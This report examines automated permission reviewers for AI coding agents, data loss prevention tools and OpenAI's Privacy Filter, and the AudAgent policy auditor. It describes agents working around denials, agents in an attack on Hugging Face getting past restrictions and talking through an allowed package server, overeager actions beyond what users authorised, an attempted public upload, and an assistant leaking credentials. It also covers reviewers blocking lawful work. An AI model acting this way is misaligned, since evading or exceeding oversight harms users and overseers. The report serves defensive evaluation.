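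The classifier decides in up to two passes. In the first, it outputs only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before it makes the final decision. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then the user's instructions. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

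A stricter rule would now apply to the log upload. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts data exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve. A developer who wants to publish the log has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

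### After a block

The session normally continues after a block. Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. The agent can continue in a safer way, for example by quoting the few relevant lines of the log in its reply, or it can ask the developer. The developer can approve one retry of the exact command, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

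Some agents try to get around a denial. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Both products therefore limit the number of denials. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns control to the user after three in a row or 20 in a session.

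### Replaying the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without auto-review. OpenAI later tested the tool on some of those agents' rollouts (complete attempts at a task) and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout tested. OpenAI describes the test as preliminary. CyberScoop quoted the report as saying that auto-review would have flagged "a multitude" of the dangerous actions, a weaker claim because it gives no proportion.

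The result suggests that a model could identify many of the steps as dangerous even when it reviewed only one agent's work at a time. But OpenAI does not say how many rollouts it tested or how it chose them. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so a handful of rollouts could easily be unrepresentative. "Most" could also mean 55% or 95%, and one missed action might have been enough to obtain a working credential.

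False alarms are a particular problem here because the evaluation told the agents to exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI says its separate safeguards against hacking would have flagged the agents' work on the evaluation as unsafe. If auto-review also flagged the assigned attacks, a high flag rate would not show that it could distinguish them from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could test this by running auto-review on rollouts in which the agents attacked only their assigned targets.

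A replay also cannot show how the agents would have responded to a denial. They had already got around several other restrictions and might have found another action that the reviewer would approve. They might also have avoided review, since auto-review examines only requests to cross a boundary and the agents exchanged messages through a package server they were allowed to use.

In ordinary use, a denial stops the action even if nobody is watching. If OpenAI had used the reviewer only to raise alerts, the outcome would have depended on its staff, as it did in June.

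### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published results for auto mode on three test sets in March.

| Test set | Size | Error measured | After the first pass | After both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data exfiltration | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

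An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic took these examples from sessions where an employee had denied the action or it was flagged afterwards. There are only 52 examples, so the 17% miss rate represents about nine actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it more than doubles the misses in both sets of dangerous actions.

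If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day similar to those in Anthropic's sample, the first pass would wrongly flag about 85 of them. The second pass would allow about 81 of those, leaving four wrong blocks a day. Each wrong block usually leads to one retry, and false alarms alone would take about 5,000 actions to bring a session to the limit of 20 denials.

The number of misses depends on the base rate, which Anthropic does not give. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, auto mode would miss one about every six days, and around 17% of its blocks would be correct because overeager actions would be so rare. If one in 1,000 were instead an attempt to exfiltrate data, auto mode would miss one about every 18 days.

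Auto mode performs much worse when instructions are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. These produced 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Agents often made such edits when the command they expected to use was unavailable. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload, and do not claim that the two conflict.

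Anthropic has since given the classifier more context about the code repository. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7% after the change.

OpenAI reports that auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, though the rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that employees had approved. The other 0.9% may not all be false alarms, because approval fatigue may have led employees to approve requests they should have denied.

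The two companies' figures come from different test sets, so they cannot show which reviewer is better. Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with auto-review and 19.03% without it, so the reviewer stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks off, which left almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test also predates a newer version of auto-review. Willison (2026), who has warned that coding agents are very vulnerable to such attacks, wanted more independent confirmation of the results.

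### Whether a person would do better

A person who reads every command carefully might catch more than the classifier does, and Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a user. But it says few users work this way. Users approved 93% of permission prompts in its March figures and 97% in its August figures. These rates alone are weak evidence that few users read carefully, since most prompts concern harmless commands.

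Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They rejected only six commands that auto mode allowed. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and the study concerned Anthropic's own product.

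Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their work.

People make better decisions when a prompt gives them enough information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The figure was 32.5% for those shown the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and 24.2% for those shown a sentence stating the combined consequence of the steps. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe,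 so the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than a developer who rarely sees an unsafe request.

Many users don't review agents' actions at all, so even an imperfect automated reviewer is an improvement for them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not explain what the command would do. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off.

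### Errors that the agent and reviewer share

If the same developer trained the reviewer and the agent, both may have learned the same mistakes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to assess other Claude models' code reviews, acknowledges that language models can favour outputs like their own.

In most of the auto mode misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting its history. An overeager agent misreads permission in the same way. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool outputs. Withholding the agent's explanations stops the agent from persuading the classifier, but it cannot help when the two models misread the user's request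 independently.

Adding a reviewer from another developer might help, but it can also block much legitimate work. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 1,215 access requests with known answers. The best reviewer, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Adding an OpenAI guardrail model and requiring both to agree removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests.

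Jing and colleagues also found that some actions were blocked by formatting errors rather than by a decision. When they asked a smaller model to set out its findings in a fixed structure, it gave no usable answer for 117 to 124 of 160 requests. Each failure blocked the action, so an operator who counted only prevented violations would have mistaken these errors for protection. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, which avoids part of this confusion.

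### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

A reviewer can approve every step and still let through a result that the user prohibited. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report and then ask to send the report. The recipient and file name are fine, and the reviewer can see the violation only if it knows how the agent made the report.

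Codex and Claude Code both give their reviewers some of the agent's earlier steps, so the reviewers can catch some of these cases. For example, if an agent writes a script and later runs it, Claude Code's classifier should assess what the script does. But the classifier does not receive tool outputs, so it may be unable to determine where a piece of data came from.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files each new file came from and checks proposed actions against the user's restrictions. In scripted tests with a complete record of events, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps and 38 of 40 that were visible in a single call. It raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless actions. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught only 16 without its record of those steps, and 51 when part of the record of events was missing.

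### Time and money

Each review by a language model adds delay and uses computing power. Anthropic's classifier reduces both by reasoning only about actions that its first pass flags and by reusing most of the material it has already processed. OpenAI runs its reviewer at a low reasoning setting, although more powerful models reviewed better in its tests. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on several subscription plans for the classifier. Neither company's account gives the delay per review. Hossain and colleagues' monitor makes no extra model calls and typically added 24 milliseconds per check.

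Human review also takes time. At the rate in OpenAI's sample, 1,000 actions a day would produce 72 approval requests. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically took 16.3 seconds to answer a conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds to answer one that showed the combined consequence. Answering all 72 requests would take about 20 or 40 minutes a day, depending on the prompt, not counting interruptions. A developer could review only the few actions that would do the most damage, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

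## Recognising protected data: pattern rules, fingerprints and OpenAI's Privacy Filter

Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, which decides on an upload without reading the file, data loss prevention (DLP) software reads the file's contents. Companies first bought DLP to monitor a few channels through which data could leave, such as email and USB drives, but the same methods can check an agent's attachments, tool calls and prompts.

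The methods require different information in advance. A pattern rule needs only the format of the data, exact matching needs the records themselves, a fingerprint needs the text of the protected documents, and a trained recogniser needs many labelled examples. All of them only recognise data and cannot determine whether a given use of it is permitted.

### Regular expressions

A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of strings. A simple one for payment cards matches 16 digits in a row, or four groups of four separated by spaces or hyphens. The software scans the text and reports every match. This takes very little computing power, and an administrator can always see why a string was reported.

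Regular expressions work well for data with a fixed format. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which combines pattern rules with a small language model, reports that the rules achieved F1 scores of 100% on email addresses and access tokens and 95.5% on bank cards in the PII-Bench benchmark (PII stands for personally identifiable information). F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high.

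Pattern rules work poorly on data without a distinctive format. A salary of 41,870 looks the same as an invoice total, and a password can be an ordinary word. When a developer tells Claude Code to run a command without asking again, it saves the whole command in a settings file, including any password in it. The security vendor Apiiro found 2,539 exposed secrets in public copies of this file, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Common scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, so Apiiro says they mostly miss passwords typed into a command line.

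Pattern rules can also miss protected data when ordinary handling changes its form. Transcription software may write a phone number in words, a PDF converter may insert a space in the middle of an account number, and a screenshot contains no text to match.

### Checksums and nearby words

Many 16-digit numbers are not card numbers, so card rules usually add a checksum, a calculation that the digits of a genuine number must satisfy. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum, designed to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10.

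For example, in the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s. They become an 8 and seven 2s, which add up to 22. The other eight 1s bring the total to 30, so the number passes. If the last digit were a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit brings the total to a multiple of 10, so a random 16-digit number passes the checksum one time in ten. If an agent sends a supplier a spreadsheet with 1,000 order numbers of 16 digits, about 100 of them will look like valid card numbers. The checksum rules out the other 900 or so, but 100 false matches are still enough to block the spreadsheet.

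The rule can also check the opening digits. Visa numbers start with 4, so a Visa rule can ignore anything else. But this doesn't filter out the shop's order numbers if they also start with 4. International bank account numbers have a stronger checksum, which a random candidate passes only about one time in 97. US social security numbers have no checksum, so a rule for them depends heavily on context.

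Context usually means nearby words. The rule might count a match only if "card", "Visa" or "expiry" appears within 50 characters. Suppose the spreadsheet also contains ten real card numbers, and one of these words appears near eight of them but near only five of the 100 false matches. The checksum alone gives 110 flags, of which 9% are correct. Adding the context condition reduces this to 13 flags, of which 62% are correct, but the rule now misses two real cards. If every row of the spreadsheet has the note "paid by card", the condition removes none of the 100 false matches.

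Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source tool for finding personal data, turns this kind of evidence into a score. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), Presidio's pattern rules give a match a score of 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the checksum, and the operator sets a minimum score. The developers chose these scores as weights, so a score of 0.85 does not mean 85% of such matches are correct.

### Exact matching against hashed records

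A company that knows which card numbers it holds can search for only those numbers. It exports the relevant columns from its database, puts the values in a standard form (without spaces or capital letters, for instance), and stores a hash of each. A hash is a fixed-length string that is easy to compute from a value but hard to reverse. The DLP software standardises and hashes the words and numbers in an outgoing message in the same way, then checks whether any of the hashes match the stored ones.

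The list of hashes is safer to store than the data, but someone who stole the list could hash every possible nine-digit number and look for matches. The company should therefore include a secret key in the hash calculation.

Exact matching nearly eliminates false alarms from order numbers. If the company has 10,000 cards on file, a random 16-digit number has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching one of them, compared with a one-in-ten chance of passing the Luhn checksum. Names are harder, because a payroll list may include people called Young or March, which are also ordinary words. The usual solution is to require two or more values from the same row, such as a surname and the matching account number in the same paragraph.

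The method fails when a value changes. If a director earns £182,400 and the agent writes "just over £180,000", the hashes don't match. The same happens with a misspelt surname, a name written in another alphabet, or a total the agent has calculated from several rows. The list also becomes outdated, so an employee who joined after the last export is not covered until the next one.

### Document fingerprints

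DLP software compares the wording of documents such as contracts and board papers, because they have no rows to match. It splits each document into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and hashes each sequence. These hashes form the document's fingerprint. To save space, the software can keep only some of them, such as those divisible by four, as long as it applies the same rule to every text.

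The sentence "The board will cut the Leeds team by thirty posts in March" has 12 words and therefore eight five-word sequences. An agent that copies the sentence reproduces all eight. If it writes "30" for "thirty", four sequences still match, so the software can recognise a lightly edited copy. But a translation shares no five-word sequence with the original, and neither does the paraphrase "Leeds will lose 30 jobs in the spring", although it reveals nearly all the same information.

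The operator also has to choose how much overlap should raise an alarm. If an agent pastes a confidential paragraph of 50 words into an email of 1,000 words, only 46 of the email's 996 sequences match, or 4.6%. A rule that requires 30% overlap would miss this, while one that requires 40 matching sequences would catch it but would also flag any message containing a long standard clause that appears in the protected contract. Ignoring sequences that are common across the company's documents reduces these false alarms.

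Fingerprints work well when an agent attaches or copies whole files, but much less well when it summarises, translates or rewrites them, which are common uses of language models. The security vendor Netskope (2026) makes the same criticism of DLP in general, that it matches patterns while AI transforms meaning. An agent can get past the filter without intending to, for example when a manager asks it for a short summary of a board paper.

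### How Privacy Filter recognises personal data

Trained recognisers learn from labelled text which words are names, addresses and so on. They can find a name that is in no database, and can use the rest of the sentence to work out whether "March" is a person or a month. They can also find names in a summary, because they don't depend on matching the original wording. Presidio combines pattern rules for structured data with a general language-processing model, spaCy, for names.

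Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April, uses one trained model for all detection. Anyone can download it, adapt it and use it commercially. It has 1.5 billion parameters (learned numerical weights) and uses 50 million of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can check text before it leaves the machine.

The model flags eight categories:

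- names of private individuals, including usernames
- private addresses
- private email addresses
- private phone numbers
- web and IP addresses that are private or identify someone
- dates that identify someone, such as a date of birth
- account numbers, including those of cards and banks
- secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

The model has no category for salaries, medical diagnoses or business plans. In the payroll file, it should flag the names and bank accounts but not the pay figures. It would flag nothing in the sentence about Leeds.

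de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, describe how OpenAI built it. They started with a language model that predicted the next token from the text before it. They then replaced its output layer with one that assigns a label to each token, and let each token draw on the text after it as well. In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw on the 128 tokens on either side. After this conversion they trained the model on public and synthetic text with the personal data marked.

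For each token, the model calculates scores for 33 labels. One label marks ordinary text. The other 32 give the category and the token's position in the item: beginning, inside, end, or an item of only one token. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St", the model should label "Ben" as the beginning of a name and "Morgan" as its end. Viterbi decoding then chooses the highest-scoring sequence of labels for the whole text that follows certain rules, such as that every item that begins must also end. The operator can adjust how readily this step starts an item. Starting items more readily raises recall and lowers precision.

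The output is a list of items with their categories. A surrounding program then masks the items, blocks the message or refers it to a person. In the documentation's example, labelling a one-line sentence took about 65 milliseconds.

### Precision and recall in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's main test of Privacy Filter used PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic data set in six European languages that the model was not trained on. Measured by token, precision was 94.0% and recall was 98.0%, for an F1 of 96.0%. When the model had to find the exact boundaries of each item, F1 was 92.6%.

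de Bourcy and colleagues also report a corrected version of the test, because the data set's labels contained errors. A second OpenAI model reviewed items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the data set had not labelled, and judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data. Human reviewers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with all of them. The correction raised precision to 96.8%, while recall hardly changed. But the review covered only items that Privacy Filter had flagged, so personal data that both the model and the data set had overlooked still does not count as a miss.

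A second test used CredData, a collection of program code with strings that look like passwords and keys. Recall was 96.5%, but precision was 74.7%, so about a quarter of the tokens the model flagged were not secrets. According to the model card, placeholders, sample credentials and other random-looking strings can cause this kind of error.

Precision could be much lower in everyday use, where personal data makes up a smaller share of the text. If 20% of the tokens in the test were personal data, the reported figures would imply a false positive rate of about 1.6%. In company email where only 1% of tokens were personal data, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 39%.

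*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) uses a more realistic procedure to compare detectors, including Privacy Filter. Before measuring recall, it sets each detector's threshold to wrongly flag a category in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real conversations with a chatbot. An operator could set thresholds the same way with a sample of its own harmless traffic.

An example in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter shows how false flags arise. The model masks six items in a short business email. Four are clearly personal: two names, an email address and a phone number. The other two are a product's launch date, which the model labels as a private date, and a project file number, which it labels as an account number. Neither seems to fit OpenAI's definitions. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports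 a similar weakness on the 100 sample texts supplied with the model. Precision was 61.9% and recall 62.7%, and dates made up 44.5% of the false flags.

### How much the model relies on clues

Nearby words also affect what Privacy Filter detects. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on about 1,200 English examples in each of three forms: the item alone, the item after a clue such as "This is my home landline number", and the item before the clue. The share of items it found varied widely.

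| Category | Recall without a clue | Recall with the clue before | Recall with the clue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Secret | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

An email address can usually be recognised by its format alone, but a phone number is hard to distinguish from other numbers without a nearby clue, such as the word "phone". The model can therefore be right not to flag a number that has no such clue. This is a problem in spreadsheets, where "phone" may appear only once, at the top of a column of hundreds of numbers. A pattern rule written for that column could detect them better.

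A clue also helps less the further it is from the data it identifies. In another test, a user announced that a code word would stand for an account number, and gave the number much later under that code word. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples of this kind. The architecture may also impose a limit. If each of the eight layers can pass information across at most 128 tokens, a clue more than 1,024 tokens away cannot affect the label, even though the model accepts texts of 128,000 tokens.

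Formatting also affects accuracy. Recall was 63.1% when unusual spacing broke up the items and 81.2% when line breaks did, but line breaks lowered precision to 45.3%, partly because the model mistook fragments of web addresses for people's names. Software can accidentally introduce unusual spacing or line breaks when it extracts text from a document.

Translation affects a trained recogniser, though less than it affects a fingerprint. On synthetic texts in 13 languages outside the main test, recall ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese.

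### Privacy Filter and Presidio compared

Privacy Filter did less well in an outside evaluation, though still better than Presidio. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran both tools without adapting them to the test data and counted only exact matches. In the results below, the first row covers six languages and the others cover English or mainly English texts.

| Test data | Presidio F1 | Privacy Filter F1 | Privacy Filter precision | Privacy Filter recall |
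|---|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic personal data | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.862 | 0.849 |
| Customer support | 0.430 | 0.596 | 0.462 | 0.841 |
| Financial documents | 0.388 | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.490 |
| Medical questions | 0.273 | 0.464 | 0.324 | 0.818 |
| Legal questions | 0.285 | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.814 |

The first row uses the same data set as OpenAI's main test, where OpenAI reported 0.926 for exact items. Uppala used a sample of 2,000 examples, which may explain part of the gap, and a different treatment of the categories might explain the rest. In the other rows, Privacy Filter usually found most of the personal data but also flagged a lot of text that wasn't personal data. The exception was financial documents, where it detected formatted account numbers well but missed personal details in running text, such as the name of an employer.

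Precision on medical and legal questions is low partly because that data set, SPY, labels only the personal data of the person asking the question. If a patient names her doctor and Privacy Filter flags the name, the flag is counted as an error, although a hospital might well want the name flagged. *GLiNER Guard* reports only recall on SPY for this reason. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a competing model, also found that Privacy Filter's recall on legal and medical text (64% to 67%) was much higher than its precision (25% to 27%).

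Much of this disagreement disappears when the model learns the operator's own rules. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter further on 10% of SPY's training examples, its F1 by token rose from 0.545 to 0.962. To get this improvement, an operator has to label its own examples, because Privacy Filter does not accept new instructions while it runs.

An administrator can add a rule to Presidio in minutes, but Uppala tested it only with its default settings. Presidio also did better than Privacy Filter at finding people's names in general English text, with an F1 of 0.497 against 0.397. Many names in such text belong to public figures, whom Privacy Filter is meant to ignore. On the same kind of text, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.027 in Ukrainian and 0.038 in Farsi, far below the 0.895 for Russian and 0.878 for Arabic in OpenAI's synthetic tests. The difference in the texts probably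 explains part of this gap, but an operator who works with Cyrillic or Arabic script should test the model before relying on it.

Presidio's average score also doesn't show which kinds of data it misses. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, sorts personal data by how sensitive it is. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, while the large language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%. When a text gave only part of an identifier, Presidio found 2%. A large model could therefore detect the most sensitive data better, but if it runs on an outside server, the operator has to send the data there before it can be checked.

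OpenAI states that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymity or legal compliance, and recommends human review for medical, legal, financial and similar work, where a missed name can expose someone and an unnecessary mask can remove a fact the reader needs.

### How often DLP stops a leak

Benchmarks measure what a detector can recognise, but companies also have to be willing to let it block transfers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among respondents whose organisation had lost data, 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* describes the 16% as a share of reported detections, and adds that just over a third of incidents were caught after the data had left.

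The survey's commercial partner was Jazz, a company that sells an AI-based alternative to conventional DLP and calls rule-based DLP broken. The 16% is not an estimate of recall. The survey asked about the most significant incident, and an attempt that DLP blocks early is less likely to become significant or to count as a loss, so the figure may make DLP look worse than it is.

The survey also found that false positives and pressure from the business limit enforcement. A company that has seen harmless spreadsheets blocked may set its DLP to record matches without stopping anything. The software is then useful mainly for investigating leaks after they happen, which is how the report says most organisations use it. Respondents chose generative AI tools as a data-loss risk more often than any other route, but only 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to these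 tools.

### When the model provider is the recipient

A coding assistant can leak data without sending an email or uploading a file. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case reported by NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product recorded the sessions. An engineer asked an assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for the one access token it needed. The file also contained production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

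The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to the outside AI service that ran the model. When it later worked in a copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials. It eventually admitted it had leaked secrets and advised replacing them. NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories, and TechRadar does not name the company or cite any independent confirmation.

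The case is plausible because, unless the model runs on the company's own machines, whatever the agent reads goes to the model's provider as part of the next request. The provider can be the unauthorised recipient even if it keeps the data secure. A company might have agreed to let the provider process its source code, but not its production passwords. DLP that checks only email and uploads would miss this transmission, and so would a network filter that allows all traffic to the provider.

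A detector on the developer's machine could check the file before its contents leave. Privacy Filter is small enough for this, and its recall of 96.5% on CredData suggests it would find most of the credentials. But it would probably make the same mistake each time it read the same file, so a password it missed in the first session would leave in all ten.

Masking every secret would also remove the token the assistant needed. A local program could show the model a placeholder and insert the real token only when the command runs. The company could also store that token separately, so the assistant had no reason to open a file full of other passwords.

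## Deciding whether a data use is permitted: the AudAgent experiment

Detecting a diagnosis in an email is not enough to determine whether the agent may send it. If a clinic's agent writes "Ms Shah has epilepsy" to her neurologist, that is a normal part of her care. Sending the same sentence to her employer violates her privacy and probably the law. DLP software that checks only the sentence has to block both emails or neither.

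### Contextual integrity

Researchers who study this problem often use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In this theory, sharing personal information respects privacy if the flow of information is appropriate, meaning that it follows the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare or work. Some norms are laws, and others are customs, such as not asking colleagues what they earn.

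An information flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is sent (in confidence, for instance, or with consent). Nissenbaum argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that all five must be specified before anyone can judge the flow. Suppose the clinic sends Ms Shah's diagnosis to her neurologist, in confidence, for her treatment. Each row below changes one element of this flow.

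| Element changed | New flow | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The clinic sends the diagnosis to her employer | Violation, unless she agreed |
| Sender | Her employer sends the diagnosis to the neurologist | Violation, unless she asked it to |
| Subject | The clinic sends her brother's diagnosis to her neurologist | Violation, unless he agreed |
| Type of information | The clinic sends the neurologist details of her divorce | Violation, unless her treatment requires it |
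| Conditions | The clinic lets the neurologist sell the diagnosis to advertisers | Violation |

Most of these verdicts have an exception, and the message rarely contains the facts that determine whether the exception applies. A detector would need information about what Ms Shah agreed to and what her treatment requires.

People also disagree about the norms. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis notes critics' argument that careful analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different verdicts. He adds that if courts adopted the theory as a legal standard, this uncertainty would favour companies, which can afford better lawyers than the people whose data they use. An automatic detector cannot settle such disagreements, so someone has to write the norms down for it in advance. Many companies already publish a privacy policy, which looks suitable for this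 purpose.

### How AudAgent checks an agent against a policy

AudAgent is a tool that compares an agent's handling of data with a written privacy policy while the agent works. It runs on the user's computer and reads the traffic between the agent's control program, the language model and any outside tools. Zheng, Chen and Hu describe it in *AudAgent* (2025). The 2026 Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium accepted the paper, according to *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), where Zheng and Hu work.

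Before the agent starts, language models translate the policy into a list of entries. Each entry has five fields: a type of data, how the company collects it, what the company uses it for, which third parties receive it, and how long the company keeps it. An entry might allow the agent to collect email addresses directly from the user, use them for the task, disclose them to Google Workspace and keep them for 30 days.

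Four models (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek) translate the policy separately, and AudAgent keeps the entries that at least three of them found. Suppose each of M models judges an entry correctly with probability α, their errors are independent, and the entry is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand. If m models include the entry, the probability that it belongs in the list is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α)^(2m − M))

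With α = 0.8 and three votes out of four, this gives a probability of 0.94. But the models are likely to share some errors. If all four always made the same mistakes, the probability would stay at 0.8 even with a unanimous vote.

While the agent runs, Presidio looks for personal data in the traffic. AudAgent records whether each item came directly from the user or through a tool, which outside service receives it, and how much time has passed since the agent collected it. AudAgent also marks an item as relevant to the task if the item appears again later. If a user supplies an email address and the agent sends a welcome message to it through Gmail three seconds later, AudAgent records the address as collected directly, relevant to the task, and received by Gmail three seconds after collection.

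AudAgent then compares the record with the policy entries. A policy may mention "contact information" where Presidio reports an email address, so AudAgent uses a hierarchy of terms in which contact information includes email addresses. It follows each item through up to three stages (collection, use and disclosure) and reports a violation if the item's record does not meet the policy's condition for a stage. It also reports any sensitive type of data that the policy does not mention.

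AudAgent displays a diagram in the user's web browser that shows the user, the model and the tools, with lines for the data that passes between them. A red box marks a line with a suspected violation, and clicking on it shows the type of data and the condition the agent may have broken. In blocking mode, AudAgent also stops the transmission.

### What the tests found

The case studies used AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. AudAgent also supports the LangChain framework and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, but Zheng and colleagues do not report separate results for these.

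In one test, a user gave a Claude agent a few details about a friend called Bob and asked it to search for more and save a contact profile. The agent included Bob's personal email address in a request to a web search tool. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's data, but the user had added a rule against sending certain addresses to outside tools, so AudAgent flagged the request.

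Another test covered US Social Security numbers. Zheng and colleagues built four agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Their developers have since replaced all four models. Each agent worked under its model developer's privacy policy, and none of the four policies explicitly protected these numbers. The user gave the agent a made-up number and asked it to search for the number on the web, then save it to the user's notes. The tool for saving notes was a disguised web search.

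All four agents refused the open search, but only GPT-4o refused to use the disguised tool. Claude and Gemini used it without any warning. DeepSeek warned that storing the Social Security number in a plain text file was risky and offered to go ahead if the user confirmed. AudAgent blocked every attempt to send the number, using a built-in rule that forbids any collection or disclosure of Social Security numbers.

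It is debatable whether Claude and Gemini did anything wrong. A user may keep their own number in their own notes, and the agents had no obvious way to know that the tool would send it elsewhere. By the standard of contextual integrity, GPT-4o refused an appropriate request, and the violation was what the tool did with the number. The test is better evidence that an agent's caution cannot protect users from a tool that secretly sends their data elsewhere, which is a good reason to monitor the traffic separately.

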